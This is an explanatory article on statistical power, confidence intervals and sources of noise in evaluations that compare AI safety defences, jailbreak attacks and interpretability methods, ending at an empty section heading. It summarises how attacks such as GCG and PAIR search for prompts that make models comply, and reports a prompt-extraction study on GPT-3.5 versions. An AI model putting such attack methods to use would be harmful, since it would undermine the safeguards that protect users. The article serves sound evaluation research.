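# Statistical power and effect sizes in comparisons of AI safety methods

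## What a comparison of safety methods measures

In much AI safety work, researchers invent a method for making language models refuse dangerous requests, or for seeing what goes on inside a model, and then show that it works better than an older or simpler one, the *baseline*. They usually do this by running both methods on the same test and comparing the scores. The scores depend partly on luck, since different test questions or a second round of training would have produced slightly different numbers. A reader therefore needs to know whether luck alone could explain the gap and how large the gap is (the *effect size*). It also helps to know whether the study had enough *statistical power*, meaning that it was big enough to detect a gap that matters.

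Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, tends to weaken the model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary instruction data that contained no safety questions, and in every case the models became substantially more willing to help with harmful requests. A defence against fine-tuning is meant to preserve the refusals. Suppose a team compares two such defences, A and B. It applies each defence to a copy of the same model, fine-tunes each copy once, and tests both on the same 100 harmful prompts. The model with defence A gives 12 harmful answers and the model with defence B gives 7, so the team concludes that B is better.

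Comparisons of other methods are largely similar. Researchers who study jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. The 12% and 7% above are also attack success rates, with fine-tuning as the attack. Researchers who study the inside of models compare *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. They also compare *probes*, simple classifiers trained on that activity to detect a concept, such as whether a request is harmful.

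Whether "B is better" follows from 12 and 7 depends on what the claim is about. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) illustrates this with two products. A company that sells an instrument for sorting blood cells wants the most accurate trained classifier it can find, however it was produced. A company that sells a mail program which learns each user's junk mail wants the best learning procedure, because the program will train afresh for every customer. Researchers often want to know which procedure will also do better on new kinds of problem, and Dietterich thought this was perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. For the invented team, the corresponding claims are about the two trained models, the two defences, and safety in general. The team has little evidence for any of these claims,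 and most of it concerns the models.

### The two trained models

One model gave 7 harmful answers to the 100 prompts and the other gave 12. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls a statement like this, which covers only the prompts tested, a descriptive claim. But future users will send other prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool and aims to estimate the average score over that pool. *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population.

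The *null hypothesis* for the invented case is that both models would give harmful answers at the same rate over the whole pool. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else assumed in the calculation, were true. Suppose the team wrote its 200 answers, 19 of them harmful, on cards, shuffled them and dealt two piles of 100. The harmful answers would split at least as unevenly as the observed 12 to 7, in either direction, in about one deal in three, so the p-value is about 0.33. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A split of 14 to 5 would have given a p-value just above 0.05.

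The convention allows two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is a declared difference between models that do not differ. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in up to one in twenty comparisons of such models. A *false negative* is a real difference that the test misses. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a stated size. Suppose the true rates over the pool are 12% and 7%. If the team repeated its experiment many times with fresh prompts and compared the totals, it would get a significant result about a quarter of the time at best. The experiment therefore had low power to detect this difference, which the team could have calculated before starting.

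Low power also makes a literature look more contradictory than it is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) considers two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, which is higher than in most studies. Both will reach significance 64% of the time. Only one will reach it 32% of the time, and readers will probably mistake this for a conflict.

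Greenland and colleagues also point out that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because the calculation assumes that it is. The calculation makes other assumptions too, including that nobody picked the result for publication because it looked good. If the invented team had tried eight defences and written up the pair with the widest gap, the p-value of 0.33 would mean very little.

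A *confidence interval* is usually more informative. It gives the range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data, again if the assumptions hold. The "95%" means that over many valid uses of the procedure, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 12 against 7, the interval runs from roughly 3 percentage points in A's favour to 13 points in B's. The interval includes zero, so the result is not significant, but it also includes a 10-point advantage for B, which any developer would want.

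So it would be a mistake to report that the defences "perform the same". *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) points out that ordinary p-value analysis can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. People often misread non-significant results as showing no effect, and how the results are presented seems to affect how often they do. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistics. Among Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when it was presented as a significance test, compared with 13% when it was presented with confidence intervals.

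The opposite mistake is to treat a significant difference as an important one. Suppose the team had used 100,000 prompts and counted 12,000 harmful answers against 11,600. The p-value would be below 0.01, but the difference would be only 0.4 of a percentage point. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but the gap may be too small to justify the expense of running a defence. This mistake is also common. In the studies that Lytsy and colleagues collected, about a third of the 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students, and of the 418 Spanish academic psychologists, believed that significance guarantees importance.

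Only an effect size indicates how important a result is, and readers need to know whether it is absolute or relative. The original result is a drop of 5 percentage points in harmful answers, or a relative reduction of 42%. The relative figure sounds much more impressive, but both come from the same 19 answers.

### Two totals, or 100 pairs

Shuffling the cards did not take into account that both models answered the same prompts. An *unpaired* comparison uses only the two totals, while a *paired* comparison uses the two models' results on each prompt. Prompts on which the models behave alike are then left out, since they favour neither.

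This can change the result a lot. Suppose all seven of B's failures came on prompts where A failed as well. The models then disagree on five prompts, and all five go against A. A fair coin tossed five times shows the same face every time in one case out of 16, so the p-value is about 0.06. Now suppose the failures never overlap. The models disagree on 19 prompts, 12 one way and 7 the other, and the p-value is about 0.36. The published totals are identical in both cases, so a reader who has only "12%" and "7%" cannot tell which case applies. (Even the luckiest overlap doesn't bring this comparison under 0.05.)

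In practice, failures tend to overlap. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular tests. In Miller's worked example, where the correlation is 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance in the estimated difference and requires only that researchers keep the item-level results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answer to each question from the randomness in which questions the test contains. Pairing reduces the part that comes from the questions, and in favourable cases researchers can then detect differences several times smaller.

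### From two models to two methods

The results so far compare two models rather than the defences themselves, because the team trained only one model with each defence. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the data. A number called the *seed* fixes those choices, and training again with a new seed gives a somewhat different model. A claim about defence B covers all the models that B would produce. Dietterich's null hypothesis for this case is that two learning algorithms have the same average error rate over randomly drawn training sets and test examples. More prompts can't settle whether that is true, because even with 100,000 prompts the team would know a great deal about two models but have only one training run for each defence.

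Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed how misleading it can be to judge methods by comparing single models. For each of seven language tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers, and labelled half of the resulting models as one approach and half as another. They then compared single models from the two groups. A sound procedure for comparing approaches should have found a significant difference in about 5% of cases, but theirs found one in 11% to 34%, depending on the task. Reimers and Gurevych attributed the excess to treating a test of two models as a test of two approaches, not to a flaw in the test itself.

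Those small networks predate the era of large language models, but the problem persists. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and scored the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a gap of nine points. That model had only a billion parameters, and some of the gap comes from randomness in generating the answers. A spread at scores near 0.8 also may not carry over to rates near 0.1. Still, anyone who reports a five-point gap between single runs ought to show that seeds alone don't produce gaps that large.

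Even several seeds may not support a general claim about "the method". *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) points out that changing only the seed gives a small and biased sample of the models a method can produce, since other training settings vary too. Using a single starting model also limits what a comparison shows. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that used 150 models and repeated the whole of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Which jailbreaks worked on a model depended far more on its pretraining run than on the data. If the invented team fine-tuned the same base model with ten seeds, it would learn how the defences compare on that base model, but not whether the ranking holds on another.

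*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing runs of the two methods and giving both runs in a pair the same seed, so that the variation they share cancels out when their results are compared.

A few runs are sometimes enough. *DACE* (2026), which presents a safety-training method, compares it with a rival method, MAGIC, using three seeds for each. The differences on the main safety measures were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between seeds, so thirty runs would have been unnecessary. The differences in willingness to answer harmless requests and in following instructions were small, and the paper attributes them to seed noise and does not rank the two methods on these measures. Only one of the study's three models was tested with multiple seeds, so the results for the other two come from single runs.

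### Safety in general

If the team now trains twenty models with each defence and B still comes out ahead, it would have good grounds for saying that B beats A on this test. To say that B makes models safer, the team would also need evidence that the result holds for kinds of harm and styles of attack that the 100 prompts may not contain, and that the count of harmful answers is a good measure of safety.

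Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often fail on this second count, whatever the sample size. They set two conditions. The quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing, and the rates must measure those quantities accurately. It would be a mistake to compare two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, and they find similar mismatches in well-cited jailbreaking studies. If the invented team had allowed ten attempts per prompt against A and one against B, the 12 and the 7 would not be comparable. The rates also depend on who decides that an answer is harmful, which is often another language model. They leave out how a model handles harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would score zero, the best possible result.

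*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes four steps in widening a claim based on test results: from a test's items to similar items, from one test to others, from tests to the underlying task, and from there to a decision about what to use. Each step needs its own evidence, and a failure at any step undermines those that depend on it. The step from one test to others requires evidence from several tasks.

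Freiesleben and Zezulka give a fairly encouraging example, from image recognition, of how well rankings survive that step. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. Oh (2026), in *Position*, reports a less reassuring result. Oh compared pairs of leading models on ten public benchmarks and checked whether the model with the higher average also won on most tasks, had a lead that was more than negligible relative to the variation across tasks, and kept that lead when a few tasks were removed. More than half of the pairs failed at least one of these checks.

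The two findings are compatible. The ImageNet models spanned years of progress, with large gaps between the early and late ones. Oh compared models near the top of a table. On the benchmark Oh examined most closely, the problem was worst among the top ten, where the differences are smallest. A ranking probably carries over to new tasks when the gap between the models is wide. Most new safety methods are compared with a strong recent baseline, so the gap is more likely to be narrow.

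## How safety and interpretability papers compare methods

When two methods score similarly, a reader needs to know how large the test was and how much the scores could have varied by chance. Several groups have searched published papers for this information. Most of them studied neighbouring fields or asked a slightly different question, so their figures give only a rough idea of what safety researchers do. The figures suggest that safety tests are usually small and that authors seldom report uncertainty.

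### Error bars and statistical tests

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark for language models. They selected these from 46,114 articles that appeared at six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtering by keyword, then with a language model and finally by hand. Of the 445 papers, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

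About 71 papers in the review, or 16%, reported uncertainty. For most papers, a single reviewer did the main reading. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46, and their agreement, averaged over all the questions, was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The main limitation here is that only 8.1% of the benchmarks measured alignment, and that benchmark papers mostly compare existing models. Papers that propose new defences have a different purpose and may report uncertainty more or less often.

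Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety papers evaluating attacks and defences rarely include uncertainty. They work on attacks and defences themselves, so their impression carries some weight, but they give no count from which to calculate a percentage.

The usual formulas for error bars assume that a benchmark's items were drawn at random from a larger pool. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew even some of their items at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. Without random sampling, an error bar is still better than none, because it shows how imprecise a score from a small test is, but it describes a pool that nobody defined.

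Machine-learning papers often left out uncertainty even before research on language-model safety began. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) examined 121 papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All of them proposed methods for learning from labelled examples. Confidence intervals appeared in 32% of the papers, and none of those papers explained how the intervals were calculated. Only 3% formally compared the new method with its baselines, for example with a significance test.

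Although 32% of papers gave an interval around each score, only 3% statistically compared the methods. Two separate intervals are a poor guide to whether the difference between methods is larger than chance would produce, especially when both methods were tested on the same items. The reviewers checked only whether a paper included a comparison, not whether it was correct.

The two reviews covered different kinds of paper, so their figures of 32% and 16% are not evidence of a decline. Király and colleagues looked at a single conference and included only work on tabular data.

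None of these reviews counted training runs or tasks, so they don't show how many safety papers compare methods using only one run of each. That is the most important weakness for a claim about methods. Fraser and colleagues and *DACE* both used several seeds, but two examples are too few to show what is usual.

### Test sets of a few hundred prompts

The size of safety tests is better documented. Beyer and colleagues report that the commonly used datasets typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only part of them. They list published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. (The critics do not spare themselves: the paper with 40 prompts and one of those with 100 had first authors who also signed this critique.)

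*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the sizes of several widely used test sets. AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and researchers use them to measure over-refusal. The last column of the table lists the true rates compatible with an observed rate of about 50%, if the prompts were independent random draws.

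| Test set | Prompts | 95% interval around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest published subsample | 40 | 34% to 66% |
| Other published subsamples | 50 | 36% to 64% |
| | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| | 159 | 42% to 58% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | 44% to 56% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 44% to 56% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 45% to 55% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 46% to 54% |

The intervals narrow slowly as the number of prompts grows. AdvBench has 13 times as many prompts as the smallest subsample, but its interval is still eight points wide. Beyer and colleagues add that the real uncertainty is probably larger, because models answer somewhat randomly and future prompts will differ from the test set.

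Subsampling can also make results hard to compare and check, whatever the sample size. Researchers cut datasets down to save computing time, focus on hard examples or remove bad prompts, and according to Beyer and colleagues, they often document the selection poorly or not at all. Two papers may then both report results "on AdvBench" while using different prompts. Readers can't compare their scores directly or check whether a defence was tested on prompts used to train it.

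Comparisons between attacks have a similar gap. Most attack methods can succeed more often with more computing, but researchers usually report one success rate at one setting, typically the one that gives the highest rate within their computing limits. Beyer and colleagues point out that this often makes an older attack look slow and compute-intensive when it would have done nearly as well with far fewer steps. Testing more prompts wouldn't fix this. Researchers would have to run both attacks with equal computing, or show how each attack's success rate changes with the amount of computing used.

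The standard practice they describe may also help explain why so many scores come without error bars. In most of these studies, the model always chooses its most probable next word, so repeating a test gives the same answers. The score then looks exact, though it still depends on the prompts and the training run.

### Security papers and developers' reports

Computer security researchers have examined their own papers more closely. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed all 72 papers centred on language models from eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, in whole or in part. The papers' authors had discussed only 15.7% of the cases.

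None of the nine pitfalls concerns sample size, seeds or significance tests, so the study does not measure how many of these comparisons had too little statistical power. About half of the papers use language models for security work, such as finding software bugs, and do not study the safety of the models. Two of the pitfalls still matter to anyone comparing methods.

The most common problem was a failure to identify the model precisely, which Evertz and colleagues found in 73.6% of the papers. None of those papers acknowledged it. To see how much this could matter, they attacked two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 times each, trying to make it reveal a secret. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version and 16.1% on the other. If a team copies a baseline's score from an earlier paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" and tests its own method on whichever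 version is now available, it could report a difference of 11.5 percentage points that comes entirely from the version.

The other was to extend a finding to models the authors had not tested, often larger ones. This affected 47.2% of the papers. Freiesleben and Zezulka described the same problem for benchmarks.

AI developers also publish safety results in the reports that accompany new models, and some of these reports omit even the raw counts. Kaur reviewed nine such public documents and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how far the results for similar prompts depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and describes it in two sentences, without saying how the documents were chosen or coded, so it can suggest a problem but not reliably show how common it is.

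The missing counts matter because readers can't calculate a confidence interval from a rate alone. A harm rate of 2% could mean 1 harmful answer in 50 or 20 in 1,000. The true rate could plausibly be above 10% in the first case, but is unlikely to be much above 3% in the second.

Even exact counts can be hard to use. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 (2023), which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives an interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that would interest users, since they receive individual responses.

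### Audits of interpretability claims

Two audits in 2026 examined whether experiments in interpretability papers show that some part of a model causes a behaviour. Neither audit recorded the papers' sample sizes, random seeds or statistical power.

Lin and Liu (2026) picked ten papers, several of them well known, and checked whether each stated the assumptions under which its experiments would support its causal claims. Their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, covers work on sparse autoencoders and probes, among other topics. None of the ten had a section for such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on a quality measure as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more partly did so.

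Lin and Liu then had two coders assess 30 papers. Again, the coders found no dedicated assumptions sections, and between 19 and 26 papers relied on a quality score in this way, depending on how disagreements were settled. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the year. They would have been very unlikely to see an assumptions section even if a paper had one, so finding none adds very little evidence. The coders also agreed poorly on how much each paper disclosed. Lin and Liu say the audit supports their argument but does not estimate how common the problem is.

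In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with what the experiments could establish. For example, a probe that detects a concept in a model's activity shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study, and they attribute the mismatch to a young field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

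This problem is different from low power, and a paper can have either one without the other. A team could train two kinds of sparse autoencoder with twenty seeds each, show clearly that one scores higher, and still be wrong that its features are the ones the model uses. A careful causal experiment could still have low power if it used only one autoencoder and a few dozen prompts. The audits give some reason to doubt what the scores in interpretability papers mean, but they don't estimate how many comparisons between interpretability methods would hold up if repeated with new seeds or datasets.

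### Why the samples stay small

The main reason is the amount of computation required. Beyer and colleagues give the example of GCG, a well-known attack that searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. At its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model to predict the next piece of text) for each prompt. It also needs 500 backward passes, which show how to improve the string and take more computation each. PAIR, a more efficient attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still takes about 60,000 forward passes per prompt.

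Running GCG on 500 prompts takes 128 million forward passes for a single model. Comparing two defences with five seeds each means attacking ten models, which takes 1.28 billion forward passes, plus the compute needed to train the models. With 50 prompts and one seed per defence, the attacks take one fiftieth as many passes, so a university group could understandably choose the smaller design.

Beyer and colleagues also give scientific reasons for small tests. Researchers can try ideas faster and more cheaply, and a small sample is enough when the effect is large. They cite Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), who needed only 50 prompts to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed almost every time. Another paper they cite found that 100 carefully chosen questions can closely approximate a model's score on a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000. That result depends on the careful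 choice of questions, so it doesn't justify using an undocumented subsample. Even a close approximation of one model's score may be too rough to distinguish two methods that are a few points apart.

When a paper uses its own selection of prompts, the next team can't reuse its scores and must retrain the models or rerun the baselines. Beyer and colleagues argue that subsampling therefore creates more work for the field as a whole, even though it saves work for one team. They would like each new dataset to come with a small fixed subset for trying out ideas, while researchers would still use the full set for their main claims. They acknowledge the risk that researchers will come to accept results on the small subset as good enough.

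The high-quality test sets commonly used to measure over-refusal are small, and cost does not fully explain why. Testing for over-refusal takes one answer per prompt, with no search for an attack, so even a group with a small budget could run thousands of prompts. CoCoNot, a newer collection, has 1,306 prompts similar to those in XSTest, but Beyer and colleagues had not seen anyone use it to evaluate a defence.

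Cost does not justify omitting a confidence interval, because a team that has already collected its answers can calculate one for the prompts without running the model again. Only estimating the uncertainty from training requires more runs. Kaur similarly argues that developers could use data they already have to publish an upper limit on the harm rate whenever a test finds no harmful answers.

### What the checklists ask for

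Conferences have rules about statistical reporting, but they are easy to satisfy. NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. One question was whether they had reported error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times" (quoted in Recht, 2025, *Standard error of what now*). By 2023 the question also allowed for other information about statistical significance.

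Recht, a machine-learning researcher, dislikes how the rules have grown, which he calls "statistics creep", but he thinks the 2021 version was reasonable. Machine learning depends so much on random choices that it makes sense to check whether a result is stable, as it often is when training a classifier, or varies wildly, as in some work with simulated robots. Fine-tuned safety defences seem to fall somewhere between the two, which is a good reason to ask their authors for this check.

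Authors can answer "no" to a checklist question. When NeurIPS introduced the checklist, it said that it expected this in some cases and would not treat it as grounds for rejection, because it wanted to burden authors as little as possible. *Paper information checklist*, a set of instructions in the same style, gives an acceptable reason for doing so: "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive". The NeurIPS template for 2026 papers still includes a checklist. A safety researcher who trains one model per defence can therefore comply fully with such a rule by disclosing this, which helps careful readers but doesn't strengthen the comparison.

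Other checklists have similar items. McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes an average for each result and a measure of variation. The 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is more specific for results that involve several experiments, and includes the exact number of training and evaluation runs. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for language-processing conferences, tells reviewers to treat checklist answers as one factor in their assessment.

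All of these questions concern variation, and an author can answer them without considering whether the experiment was big enough to detect the difference being tested. Two newer proposals address experiment size. Bean and colleagues want benchmark authors to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all the main scores. Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each type of harm, including exact counts, the number of answers per prompt and the smallest effect, fixed in advance, that the test was designed to detect.

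Kaur's claim that laboratories already hold the data for every entry seems optimistic. One entry is how often the same attack procedure would draw harmful answers from a model that is in fact acceptably safe, and Kaur concedes elsewhere that this is hard to estimate. But any developer could publish the counts and sample sizes now.

A third approach is to collect published results and show readers what is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that does this for about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one of a few basic settings needed to repeat the test was missing. These settings include the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported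 on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

The tool draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and user contributions, so it may count a setting as missing if it appears only in a paper's appendix. It also doesn't check seeds. It flags scores for the same test as divergent when they differ by more than 5%, whatever the size of the test, so a flag on a small test may reflect only chance.

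Reuel and colleagues found that organisations often report different scores for the same model and benchmark, which should worry anyone who copies a baseline's score from someone else's table. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the threshold. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, and others come from differences in how the organisations ran the test. Either could also explain a new method's advantage over a copied score.

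It is hard to tell whether the conference checklists have changed what authors do. Bean and colleagues' sample grew every year, so most of its 445 papers appeared after NeurIPS began asking about error bars, yet only 16% of the sample included any uncertainty estimate or test. But NeurIPS was one of six conferences in the sample, and the share might have been lower without the question. Beyer and colleagues think voluntary rules are too weak. They want conferences to make the requirements mandatory and reviewers to reject papers that ignore them. They also want separate guidelines for each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take a general rule seriously when their own experiments can't meet it.

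## Where the noise comes from and what to count as one observation

Researchers who report error bars have to decide which sources of variation to include. A model's harm rate would differ somewhat with other prompts, other answers from the same model, or another judge, training run or benchmark. Testing more prompts reduces only some of this noise.

### Five sources of variation

The choice of prompts matters most in very small tests. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models trained on their own answers to mathematics problems, and also checked whether this training weakened their refusals. With ten prompts, refusals seemed to fall by 10 percentage points, but the drop did not hold up with 50 prompts.

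Even with fixed prompts, a model's answers vary, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues sent the same 440 unsafe requests to one fine-tuned model five times, and the scores varied enough that chance in a single run could have changed a researcher's interpretation. Making the model always choose its most probable next word, as many safety researchers do, doesn't remove all the variation. When Xu and colleagues gave a model the same 200 problems twice with this setting, 16 of its answers changed between right and wrong. Only 4 changed when they sent the requests one at a time, so most of the variation came from how the server batches requests.

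The judge, usually another language model, may give the same answer a different score when asked again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single scores to this noise and the rest to real differences between questions. One judge may also be consistently stricter than another. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scores differed two to four times as much between three judges as they did between ten repeats by one judge. On one measure, two judges gave the same answers average scores of 0.898 and 0.823.

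A judge's strictness cancels out of the comparison if it is the same for both methods, but not if the judge reacts to the style of one method's answers. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from their own tests of defences against fine-tuning. Their automatic harm score counts words such as "harm", "illegal" and "address". A polite refusal that used all three would score 30, while dangerous instructions that avoided the listed words would score 0.

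Training adds more variation, which comes from the base model, the training data recipe, and the fine-tuning seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* measures the three separately.

Finally, a method can work on one task and fail on another. Xu and colleagues tried a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On problems that the model could solve about half the time, it gained 19 problems and lost 9. They then trained it on harder problems and tested it on AIME, a US mathematics competition. In all three runs, the model ended up repeating itself until it hit the length limit on most problems. More runs on the easier problems would not have revealed this failure.

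### Adding up the sources

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is convenient here because the variances of independent sources add up. For a method's average score, the sum is roughly:

variance of the mean = V(task) ÷ tasks + V(seed) ÷ runs + V(prompt) ÷ prompts + V(answer) ÷ answers + V(judge) ÷ judges

Each V is the variance that one source would cause alone. "Answers" means the total number of answers, so two runs on 100 prompts, with five answers per prompt in each run, give 1,000. Noise from asking the same judge again is counted with the answers, since each answer gets a fresh verdict. V(judge) covers only differences in strictness between judges.

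This simplification leaves out combinations, such as a seed that does badly only on certain prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a fuller version that includes them. It also treats the scoring method as a fixed choice instead of a random draw. Averaging over more prompts does not reduce the effect of that choice, so a team should try several scoring methods or report how much the result depends on the one it used.

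*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences between questions were the largest source of variance in a single score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. But after averaging over the benchmark's many questions at the default setting, differences in strictness between judges made up more than 94% of the remaining variance. These were quality scores, and verdicts on whether an answer is harmful may depend less on the judge.

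The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Suppose a defence has a true harm rate of 10%, and its rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Suppose also that prompts and answers contribute equally to the remaining noise, and that the judge and task stay fixed. The *standard error* in the last column is the square root of the summed variance, and an estimate usually falls within two standard errors of the true value.

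| Runs | Prompts | Answers in total | Variance from seeds | Variance from prompts and answers | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.09 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With one run, going from 1,000 prompts to 10,000 barely reduces the standard error, and even a million prompts could not bring it below 2.0. Ten runs on 1,000 prompts need the same number of answers as one run on 10,000, but give a standard error less than half as large. With only 1,000 answers in total, though, ten runs do about as well as one.

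For a comparison of two such defences with one run each, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way, however many prompts the team used. The invented team's gap between 12% and 7% would fall within that margin. The team could not tell this from its own data, because one run of each defence does not show how much results vary between runs.

### When observations are not independent

The simplest formulas for error bars and p-values treat every answer as separate evidence. But as Kaur points out, benchmark designers often write prompts by rewording a modest number of templates. A model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the others, so ten wordings of one request are less informative than ten unrelated requests.

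The usual correction is to divide the number of observations by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and r is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. The result is the *effective sample size*. Clustering makes no difference if r is 0, but if r is 1, the observations in a cluster are copies of one another, so the design effect is m and each cluster counts as one observation.

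In Kaur's example, m = 10 and r = 0.1, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. A test with 500 prompts in 50 families would be worth about 263 independent prompts, and its error bars should be 38% wider than the simple formula gives. If the differences between two equally safe models were clustered to this degree, a team that ignored the clusters would get a significant result about 16% of the time instead of 5%. Kaur notes that the correction is approximate and prefers a statistical model that includes the variation between families directly.

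Much smaller correlations matter when clusters are large. All the answers from one training run form a cluster, because the randomness in that run affects all of them. In the table's example, the correlation between two answers from the same run is only about 0.004. With 10,000 answers in the cluster, the design effect is about 45, so the team learns about as much about the defence from them as it would from 220 independent answers.

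Interactive attacks can mislead in the same way. If an expert sends a model a hundred probes and adjusts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts all hundred as one trial. A second trial would have to start over with a different expert or seed.

The unit is also unclear in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) were flagged, but not how many of the 1,640 answers, five per prompt, were harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to Kaur, the card says that about half of the answers to one flagged prompt were affected, but this narrows the range only slightly.

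A developer worried about people who keep retrying would want the share of prompts, while one interested in ordinary use would want the share of answers. An easy mistake is to divide 4 by 1,640, which mixes a count of prompts with a count of answers and makes the result look as good as possible. Even with the right count, it would be wrong to treat the 1,640 answers as independent. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the effective sample size about 547.

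One observation should be a prompt (or a family of prompts) when the claim is about one trained model, a training run when it is about a method, and a task when it is about safety in general.

### How large seed noise is

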